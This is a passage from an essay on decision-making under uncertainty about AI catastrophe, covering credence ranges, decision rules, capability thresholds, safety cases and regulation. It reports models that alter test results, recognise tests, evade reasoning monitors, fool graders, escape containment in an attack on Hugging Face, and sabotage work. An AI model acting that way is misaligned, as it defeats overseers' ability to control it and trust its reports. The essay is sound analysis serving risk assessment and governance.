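The researcher Philippe Smets used a different conversion for decisions, called the pignistic rule after the Latin word for a wager. It splits the ignorance equally between the possible outcomes. Smets (2005) argued that the rule is unavoidable for anyone who accepts expected utility theory, in which people rank options by their probability-weighted average value. The rule gives the expert at [0.2, 0, 0.8] a more sensible 60%. But it raises the result for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] from 25% to 50%, and the result for the sceptics' possible answer from 0.1% to 25%. The choice of conversion can therefore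 matter as much as the whole disagreement between the two groups.

Like Alexander's 50% for someone with no knowledge, an equal split also depends on how one divides up the question. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a route to catastrophe with four uncertain points: whether AI that can do all human work arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are wrong from the start, and, if they aren't, whether they go wrong later and can't be corrected. Giving each a probability of 50% yields

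0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 19%.

Someone who knows nothing can thus reach 50% with one question or 19% with four. Converting the three numbers loses information. The numbers are still guesses, and Lohn accepts that experts may guess belief and plausibility less accurately than probability, because analysts have more practice with probability. His main aim is clearer communication.

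### Combining two experts

Lohn also shows how to combine experts' answers. One of his invented experts is 15% certain of catastrophe and the other is 20% certain. If both count everything else as evidence against catastrophe, their numbers are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying them gives

- agreement on catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- agreement on no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- contradiction: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

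Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, so the belief in catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 4.2%. Plausibility is also 4.2%, because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule treats the contradiction as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

The result changes much more if the experts meant that they were ignorant about the rest. Their numbers are then [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], and both rules give a belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32% and a plausibility of 100%. An analyst who has only the original 15% and 20% can't tell which calculation to use.

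Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts mostly read the same papers. If ten of them had read the same article and each answered [0.15, 0, 0.85], the rules would count the article ten times and raise the belief to 1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80%. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average and would leave the belief at 15%. Real experts share some but not all of their evidence, and nobody has measured how much.

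Dempster's rule can also go badly wrong when experts strongly disagree. One expert might give 99% to extinction and 1% to permanent disempowerment, while another gives 99% to no catastrophe and 1% to permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment is the only outcome both allow, so the rule gives it 100%, though both experts thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives it 0.01% and treats the remaining 99.99% as ignorance, which is far more reasonable. Lohn concedes that such methods can produce paradoxes and that none is always best.

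### Ranges of credence

Another option is to keep a set of probabilities, which philosophers call imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares them to a committee, where each member has a precise credence that fits the evidence. When new evidence arrives, every member applies Bayes' rule. If the members' credences run from 0.1% to 25%, a test result that is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not moves the range to between 0.3% and 50%.

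A range of probabilities can show a difference in evidence that a single number can't. If a coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, it is reasonable to have a credence of 50% in heads on the next toss. Many people would also say 50% for a possibly biased coin that nobody has tossed, but only because they have no reason to favour either side. With imprecise credences, the tested coin stays at 50% and the untested one gets a range from 0 to 100%.

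People's bets often reflect this difference. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg devised, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. Both choices can make sense if people give blue a range of probabilities, from 0 to 2/3, and prefer known odds. A less flattering explanation is that people suspect anyone who offers a bet on an unknown mix of having an advantage.

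Ranges can also come from precise figures. If tests miss a dangerous system 60% of the time and attempts to shut it down fail 70% of the time, the chance that both fail is anywhere between 30% and 60%. Multiplying the two figures gives 42%, but that assumes the failures are independent.

The drawback is that someone who starts with too wide a range can't learn from evidence. If the range for AI catastrophe runs from 0 to 100%, no evidence can narrow it, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 0 or 100%. The statistician Peter Walley recommended starting slightly inside those limits. This works, but choosing the starting range then requires judgement again.

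New information can even widen a range of probabilities. Suppose a friend takes a fair coin and paints over its markings. She then writes a statement you know nothing about on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 50%. The coin lands with the statement showing, so it has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Your credence in heads must now match your credence in the statement, which is the whole range from 0 to 100%. Some philosophers think this proves that imprecise credences are defective, because you seem to have learned nothing about the coin. Defenders reply that you have learned something, but you don't know what it means.

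Lohn's belief and plausibility work as the two ends of such a range in the die example, where the chance of a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail after someone has combined the views of conflicting experts. A range also shows disagreement between experts more clearly than an average does. The average of 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6%, which neither group believes.

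### Four rules for choosing

Even after describing what we don't know, we still need a way to decide what to do. We can compare decision rules using the example of a company that can release a powerful AI system now or delay it. Delay would halve the damage if the system is dangerous, but the company would lose the benefits if the system is safe. The values in this example are invented.

| Policy | System is dangerous | System is safe |
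|---|---|---|
| Release | −100 | +60 |
| Delay | −50 | 0 |

*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by the decision-maker's best credence that it will happen. At a credence of 25% that the system is dangerous, release has an expected value of 0.25 × (−100) + 0.75 × 60 = 20, and delay has an expected value of −12.5. Release remains better until the credence reaches about 55%.

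*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result is −100 with release and −50 with delay, so maximin favours delay.

*Minimax regret* compares each result with the best the company could have done in the same situation, and the shortfall is called regret. Releasing a dangerous system leaves the company 50 worse off than delaying it would have, while delaying a safe one leaves it 60 worse off than releasing it would have. Under this rule, the company chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is release.

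The *precautionary principle* has several versions. Under a mild one, lack of proof does not justify postponing affordable precautions against serious harm. Under a strong one, nobody may do something that could cause irreversible harm until someone has shown it is safe. If the −100 represents irreversible harm, the strong version requires delay.

Two of the rules favour release and two favour delay, but higher stakes change this. If a dangerous system would cause a loss of 1,000 after release and 500 after delay, minimax regret also favours delay. Expected value does too if the credence that the system is dangerous is above about 11%, so the sceptics, at 0.1%, would still release the system, while the concerned group, at 25%, would delay it.

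Maximin needs no probabilities, but it ignores information that matters. It would favour delay even if the system had only a one in a billion chance of being dangerous and could cure every cancer. Minimax regret does take lost benefits into account, but its choice can depend on options that nobody should choose. In the original example, suppose a complete ban is also possible, worth 0 if the system is dangerous and −40 if it is safe. The greatest regret is then 100 for release, 60 for delay and 100 for the ban. Adding the ban switches the choice from release to delay, even though the ban itself is rejected.

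The strong precautionary principle has a worse problem, because it can forbid both releasing the system and delaying it. Release might be catastrophic, but so might delay, if a more careless rival releases a system first or a pandemic arrives that the system could have stopped. Growiec and Prettner accept that AI might reduce other extinction risks, for example by designing vaccines, though it might also increase them by designing pathogens. They consider those risks much smaller than the risk from AI itself. They may be right, but they are comparing probabilities, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

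The mild version avoids the contradiction because it recommends only precautions whose burden is small compared with the harm. Someone applying it still has to decide how large a burden is acceptable.

### Break-even probabilities

One can often answer that question without knowing the probability. Take a policy that costs 1 and halves the chance *p* of a loss *L*. The expected loss falls from *pL* to *pL*/2, so the policy is worth its cost when *pL*/2 is more than 1, or

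*p* > 2/*L*.

One unit of loss is 1% of what the world produces in a year, so a loss of 100 is a year's output and a loss of 10,000 is a century's. The table applies the formula to some of the credences experts have given. It treats them all as probabilities of the same loss, though they refer to different outcomes.

| Loss | Break-even probability | Sceptics (0.1%) | Superforecasters (0.38%) | AI experts (3%) | Concerned group (25%) |
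|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The groups would all consider the policy worthwhile for any loss above 2,000, such as 10,000, even with probability estimates that differ by a factor of 250. They would all reject it for any loss below 8. Between 8 and 2,000, the decision depends on whose estimate one accepts.

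Whether a policy is worthwhile often depends on the value assigned to the loss rather than on the probability. Two people who both put the risk at 0.1% will disagree about the policy if one values human extinction at 10 years of world output and the other at 100. Many people would put it higher still, since extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Some would still reject the policy, because at Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, the loss would have to exceed 100,000 years of world output to justify it.

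The most doubtful assumption is probably that the policy halves the risk. If it cuts the risk by only 1%, the break-even probability rises to 100/*L*, which is 1% for a loss of 10,000. The policy might also backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI. If the policy has a 60% chance of halving the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by half, the expected cut is 10%, and the break-even probability is 10/*L*. If both chances are 50%, the policy isn't worth its cost at any probability. People who agree that the risk is serious can therefore reasonably reject a particular policy.

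The size of the loss is also uncertain. Carpenter and colleagues want insurers to estimate the cost of imagined disasters. They recommend that the people who write the scenarios be independent of those who estimate their likelihood and cost. This seems sensible, since someone who has spent a month writing a frightening scenario may come to think it more likely.

### Accepting risk for faster growth

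Growiec and Prettner ask how high the probability of extinction could be before a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up the benefits of advanced AI. They don't try to predict the probability itself.

In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year as long as people make the decisions. If an AI system takes over and has the right goals, growth rises to 30% in their main example. If it has the wrong goals, everyone dies at once. The planner adds up welfare over all future years and counts later years for less, at a rate of 3% a year. The gamble is worth taking if

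*p* < 1 − (welfare without a takeover ÷ welfare after a good takeover).

The answer depends mainly on how much extra consumption is worth to people who already have plenty. In the main example, the value of consuming *C* times the minimum needed to survive is 2 × (1 − 1/√*C*). However rich people become, this never reaches 2. A rise from 100 times the minimum to 10,000 times increases the value only from 1.8 to 1.98. The planner would therefore risk human extinction for faster growth only if the chance was below 0.28%. (One passage in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.)

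If the value of consumption instead follows the logarithm of *C*, the same rise from 100 to 10,000 doubles that value. The planner would then accept a risk of up to 45%, about 160 times the limit under the previous assumption.

Growiec and Prettner prefer the lower figure because it fits most studies of how people feel about financial risk. But they warn that these findings may not apply to how humanity should feel about extinction. They add that a few political leaders or company heads will probably make the decision, and that these people may be much more willing to gamble than most.

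The 0.28% also depends on a starting level of consumption that looks wrong. The paper's results fit its formulas if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. If a person needed $500 a year to survive, average consumption would be over $23 million a year per person. With a more realistic 50 times the minimum, the same formula gives a tolerable risk of about 9%, because people who are less rich gain more from faster growth. That is still well below many expert estimates.

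Discounting later years at 3% also has an odd effect. The planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because everything that happens after 196 years counts for only about 0.28% of what it would count for today. Someone who thinks that people born in 200 years matter as much as people alive now should reject this part of the calculation.

The model has only two options, taking the gamble immediately or never taking it. A planner who could wait while researchers made AI safer would have reason to demand a lower risk before taking the gamble. Growiec and Prettner partly address this by asking how much the planner would pay for safety. Using the logarithm, they find it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

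The argument for spending more is probably right, since current spending is close to zero as a share of world output. But the 87.5% figure is the price of removing the risk completely, which no available measure would do. The model can't be used to estimate how much another billion dollars would reduce the risk.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

If a large enough loss can justify a precaution at almost any probability, it can also justify strange precautions. Suppose a stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill a quadrillion people by magic if you refuse. You think there is one chance in a trillion that he can do it. The expected number of deaths if you refuse is 1,000, so it seems that you should pay, but hardly anyone believes this.

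The same thing can happen with AI. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, a project that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average. It would have a higher expected value than a vaccination programme that was sure to save 9,000. But nobody can tell whether a project lowers the risk by one in a trillion or raises it by the same amount.

One solution is to limit how valuable anything can be, as in Growiec and Prettner's main example, where every year of consumption is worth less than 2. Another is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but this lets people ignore a large risk by dividing it up. If 1,000 companies each run a one-in-a-million risk of disaster and all ignore risks below one in 100,000, none of them acts on a combined risk of about 0.1%.

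This is a serious problem for expected value reasoning in general, but a weak objection to most precautions against AI. People who put the risk at 1% or 10% aren't relying on tiny chances, and homeowners insure against fires less likely than that. The objection matters more for someone who puts the risk at one in a billion, and for anyone who defends a project with almost no measurable effect by pointing to the size of the future.

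### Whether ranges lead to inconsistent choices

Using a range of probabilities instead of a single one avoids false precision, but it can make choices inconsistent. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes a common rule called maximality, under which you prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in your range. Otherwise you may choose either.

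If the probability is somewhere between 0.1% and 25%, the policy that costs 1 and halves the risk is clearly worth adopting when the loss is 10,000, because it breaks even at 0.02%, below the entire range. If the loss is 100, the policy breaks even at 2%, which is inside the range, so the rule allows a government to adopt the policy or reject it.

The philosopher Adam Elga showed how this freedom can lead to a bad decision. Someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on the same toss of a coin that may be biased to any degree. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. The other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The expected value of each bet could be anything from −10 to 15, so you are free to refuse it. But if you refuse both, you give up the certain gain of 5 you would get by taking both.

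Someone with a single credence can't make this mistake. The bet that wins on tails is worth taking if their credence in heads is below 60%, and the other is worth taking if it is above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. Maximin does no better than maximality here, because it rules out any single bet that could lose 10.

A government could easily end up in the same position. One programme might help only if AI is dangerous, and another only if it is safe. Officials who judge each programme separately could reject both, even if funding both would certainly leave the country better off.

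Elga concluded that rational credences should be precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers have since found a decision rule for ranges that forbids refusing both bets, as Elga has acknowledged. Bradley and Steele reply that this rule has strange results in other cases, and that a rule may reasonably allow refusing both bets without recommending it. In his doctoral thesis, Bradley also criticises the older "Dutch book" arguments that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose money. For example, someone who was 60% sure of rain and 60% sure of no rain might pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on each, and so spend $1.20 to win $1. A person with a range of probabilities can avoid this by refusing bets that look bad at some probabilities within it.

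Elga's example is still a good reason to consider related decisions together. Together, his two bets are worth 5 at every probability, so even maximality recommends accepting both. A government that reviewed its two programmes in the same budget would also see their combined value, without having to agree on how dangerous AI is.

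## What do developers, evaluators and governments use in its place?

Companies rarely use decision rules like these when they train or release a model. Most list abilities that would call for stronger safeguards and test whether a model has them. Some also write out a full argument that a model is safe, or let outsiders check their conclusions. Researchers, meanwhile, map the ways a disaster could happen. These methods let people act without a probability of catastrophe, though they usually still rely on guesses about parts of that probability.

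### Thresholds for self-improvement

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Building codes often use similar thresholds, for example by requiring a second staircase in buildings above a certain height. The builder can measure the height and doesn't have to estimate the chance of a fire.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can do AI research without people. One sign would be that a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for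 several months. OpenAI promises tighter security at High, and at Critical it promises to stop further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated none of the company's three new models as High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November and quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold but GPT-6.2 Sol does not. OpenAI calls Astra the first such model it has deployed externally, so an unreleased model may have met the threshold earlier.

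OpenAI based the rating on tests in which the model had to

- find out why a research experiment had failed, from its code and logs
- write a program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- cut the time needed to train a small language model
- improve an already trained model on a fixed budget
- compete against reference solutions in machine-learning contests.

The definition describes how much the model helps a whole company of researchers. None of these tests measures that directly, so someone has to judge what the scores imply about it. thezvi thinks the tests are too few to be informative on their own but good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model, which seems fair.

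The High rating matters because a model that reaches it could undermine safety work from inside the company. OpenAI describes a model that alters test results, produces unsuitable training data or gives researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Each of these actions could look like ordinary work, pass review and weaken the safety measures for later models. OpenAI has responded with more monitoring and stronger containment. But it also reports that the new Astra, which reached the High rating, shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. In some tests Astra is also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so the monitoring that the rating calls for has become weaker in one respect.

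Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold by results instead. Rodriguez describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In August 2026 it said that it had not reached this point. That autumn, it warned in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration, according to the text reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading her colleagues' findings and the policy, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

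Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as acceleration by AI. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, with 80% of the extra speed due to AI. Without that help, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic is short of the threshold if AI itself has to double the pace, but has reached it if the pace only has to double with AI as the main cause. At the top of METR's range, where the pace has tripled, the same calculation gives 2.1, and Anthropic has passed the threshold on either reading. So applying a rule that was supposed to avoid probabilities still requires estimating the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

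In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A rule about configurations might be easier to check than a rule about how much an agent speeds up research, which a company has to estimate. For instance, the company could require extra approval whenever an agent is able to start a training run on its own, which it can check in its list of permissions.

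Thresholds also depend on the company that sets them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, accuses Anthropic of abandoning its promise to pause unsafe work and of removing key tripwires for self-improvement. Steven Pinker, who rejects most predictions of AI doom, signed the statement against Anthropic that the Institute is promoting, so people can evidently object to a company's actions without agreeing on a probability. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", and that government, academia and civil society should help set and oversee the thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now accepts part of this. He thinks the two companies' policies may have to become mandatory standards involving outside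 auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

### What a rating of "low" rests on

In 2026, Anthropic published two Risk Reports that rate the danger from its models in words. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the August report's cut-off date as 15 July. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four kinds of threat had become more serious since the previous report, but none was above "low". The risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests of that risk had saturated, which means they can show that a model has reached the top of their scale but not how far its abilities extend beyond it.

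METR reviewed both assessments of automated research. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim, but did not say that the risk was high. For the July models, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the self-improvement threshold, which is meant as an early warning. These judgements are compatible because a model can speed up research a great deal without having any dangerous aim, and even a model with such an aim might be unable to do anything catastrophic.

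METR also found that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging people's work was "very low but not negligible". METR drew on Anthropic's own tests, outside research, its measurements of how long a task the model could complete, and unpublished material from Anthropic. It also counted several weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence. That record is good evidence against frequent, easily noticed harm, but it does little to rule out sabotage that happens only in rare circumstances or looks like an honest mistake.

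A rating of "low" also doesn't show how the risk adds up over time. Suppose it means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in each six-month reporting period. If the periods are independent, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. If "low" means 1%, the chance over ten years is about 18%. So Evan Hubinger of Anthropic can consistently call the risk from present models low and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, even without assuming that more capable models will be riskier.

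The meaning also depends on what the risk is compared with. thezvi points out that Anthropic uses both absolute and marginal risk in the August report. Absolute risk is the whole danger from a model, while marginal risk is the danger it adds when other companies have similar models. If rivals' models already create a 10% risk and one more model raises it to 10.5%, the new model's marginal risk is half a percentage point. With twenty such companies, each could truthfully call its contribution small while the world faced a large risk. Marginal risk is useful for deciding whether one company should stop alone, but it is a poor guide to whether all of them should.

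METR asks a narrower question than whether AI will turn on humanity. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", in which agents inside an AI company operate without permission and outside its control. Evaluators can look for the conditions this would need, such as agents with wide access and gaps in the monitoring. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But reviewers who have to ask for access can later lose it, and at Anthropic in the autumn the redactions covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

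OpenAI has started to place reviewers inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which are to evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication, which matter because the company under review controls the building and the data. Anthropic has also promised embedded evaluators. In the statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce, Sam McCandlish also announced that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy. None of these measures requires a company to stop when the reviewers disagree with it.

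### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain has required offshore oil operators to write one since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which 167 people died. The operator breaks its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a regulator can look for the weakest part.

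The main claim about an AI agent might be that it can work on a company's research for the next three months without causing severe harm. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that could support such a claim, all of which now have problems.

| Argument | Evidence that would support it | Present difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The system is unable to cause the harm | It fails at the necessary tasks | Some of the best tests have saturated |
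| Controls would stop it | Monitors catch staged attempts at sabotage | GPT-6.2 Astra evades some monitoring better than its predecessor |
| It is trustworthy and would not try | It behaves well in tests | Models often recognise tests |
| Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | The advisers have been right before | Nobody has shown that such advisers can be trusted with this |

A developer can combine the arguments. If testers stage 300 sabotage attempts and the monitors catch all of them, the monitors probably miss fewer than 1% of such attempts. This would support the claim about controls even if nobody knew whether the agent would ever try sabotage, but it would not cover kinds of sabotage the testers hadn't thought of.

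In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to stop a frontier training run unless they had a safety case, meaning a good argument for continuing. This would reverse the burden of proof used with thresholds, where training continues unless a test shows that the model has reached the limit. A safety case is hard to write partway through training because the model doesn't yet have the abilities that might make it dangerous. A developer could write a case for only the next stretch of training and then test the model again. This works if abilities grow gradually, but less well if a dangerous one appears between two tests.

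A safety case can fail even for machines that engineers understand well. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because the people writing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI company with a launch date has a reason to make the same assumption. Paying a separate team to write the case against release would help, and so would publishing both cases.

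A safety case makes gaps in the reasoning harder to hide, but even with a sound one, someone still has to decide what counts as "acceptably safe" and how large a gap is tolerable.

### Failure modes and scenarios

Failure-mode analysis starts with the ways a system could go wrong, whereas a safety case starts with the claim that it is safe. Engineers often score each failure from 1 to 10 on how bad it would be, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. A worn brake hose might get 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 and a faulty dashboard light 2 × 4 × 1 = 8, so the engineers deal with the hose first.

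Sienicki and Sienicki use the idea without the scores, since nobody could calibrate the scores for AI. They list barriers that would have to fail before a misaligned system could cause an existential catastrophe: technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and the means of preservation or recovery.

In the attack on Hugging Face, alignment failed because the agents tried to fool a grader rather than do their task. Containment failed because they could exchange messages and reach an outside company. Intervention was late because OpenAI learned of the attack only about a week after it happened. Recovery worked, since Hugging Face locked the agents out and kept operating. Even without a probability, these results suggest spending money on isolating test environments and noticing escapes sooner.

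Sienicki and Sienicki give recovery more attention than most writers on AI risk do. A city could practise running its hospitals and water supply for a week without any AI system, to find out how long the work takes by hand. The exercise would help whether the systems had turned on people, broken down or been taken over by a criminal. It would help less with a gradual loss of control, which depends on whether people can still take back the decisions they have handed over. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegating decisions doesn't by itself disempower people if they keep real rights to decide and have other systems to switch to.

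A list of failures without scores doesn't rank them. A fault that nobody has ever seen may appear next to one that happens every week, and a reader can't tell which deserves more money.

Carpenter and colleagues propose reintroducing numerical estimates by having insurance underwriters assess written disaster scenarios. Officials would summarise the estimates, and everyone involved would repeat the exercise regularly.

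In a simplified mathematical model, catastrophes are divided into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Events occur at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected annual loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. Suppose AI incidents have so far cost $5 million each and happened twice a year, giving an expected loss of $10 million a year. Underwriters then consider two imagined disasters, with invented figures.

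| Event | Average rate | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents already seen | Twice a year | $5 million | $10 million |
| Week-long failure of payment systems | Once in 100 years | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Long failure of several national power grids | Once in 1,000 years | $500 billion | $500 million |

An analyst who relied only on past incidents would miss more than 98% of this total. Carpenter and colleagues call the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones the Lucretius problem. They think their process could also calm exaggerated fears, because a vague disaster looks less likely once someone has to write down how it would happen.

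If the power grids fail once in 10,000 years instead, their share falls from $500 million to $50 million, and no record could show which rate was right. Insurance also couldn't compensate anyone after human extinction, so the method seems most useful for disasters that people would survive.

### The case for a numerical limit

Regulators in some other dangerous industries set numerical limits. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that would destroy the plane should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. In 2025, Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before they build one. He named this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who wanted the first atomic bomb test to go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was tiny.

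There is a good case for setting a maximum tolerable probability. It would force companies to say what they mean by "low" and let the public compare one company with another. It would also make the ethical question explicit, because a company that accepts a 1% chance of losing control accepts it on behalf of people who never agreed. And it would give companies a reason to develop better ways of estimating the risk, which they may otherwise put off.

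No developer can yet show that it complies with such a limit. Suppose the limit is one in a million a year, and a company's agents do 10 million tasks a year. Each task may then carry a risk of at most one in 10 trillion. Since *n* trials without a failure rule out a risk above about 3/*n*, the company would need 30 trillion tasks without a failure, which would take three million years. The trials would also have to be independent, and the model would have to be unable to tell them from real use. The company will probably replace that model within months.

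Aircraft makers test parts, measure how often they fail, and combine the rates in a model of the whole aircraft, instead of flying it for three billion hours. AI companies have neither the rates nor a tested model to combine them in. Tegmark's example of the first nuclear test is encouraging in one respect, because physicists assessed the risk of igniting the atmosphere without any past cases to count. But they could use tested knowledge of how nuclei react, and no comparable knowledge exists for a trained model's aims.

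A strict limit would therefore amount to a ban for now. Supporters can reasonably accept this, since engineers can't open a bridge without showing that it will hold. Opponents can reply that the rule would block safe systems as well as dangerous ones, and that a ban has to work in practice and do more good than harm.

In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested a compromise. Developers would first decide how much risk is tolerable and use that figure to help set their capability thresholds, which would at least give them a reason to choose one level over another. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of risk are so unreliable.

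Regulators could also set numerical standards for things that companies can measure now, such as catching 99% of planted sabotage attempts or being able to stop all their agents within ten minutes. An inspector could check both. Passing would not prove that the chance of catastrophe was below any particular level, but OpenAI would have failed the second test in July 2026 if its staff had needed to notice the attack before stopping the agents.

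### What governments ask for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence for governments but makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes using several layers of safeguards so that one failure need not lead to disaster. It also describes a dilemma for officials. If they act early, their measures may prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm they want to prevent may come first.

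California has gone further with a law passed in September 2025, whose main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what it does when a model reaches them, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. If a company changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

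The California law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. One of the causes it covers is a model evading its developer's control. The law doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material".

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, to assess and reduce risks on a European scale, to report serious incidents and to protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, based on what a model can do, and state which levels they find acceptable. They may also estimate the probability, but the code doesn't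 set a maximum.
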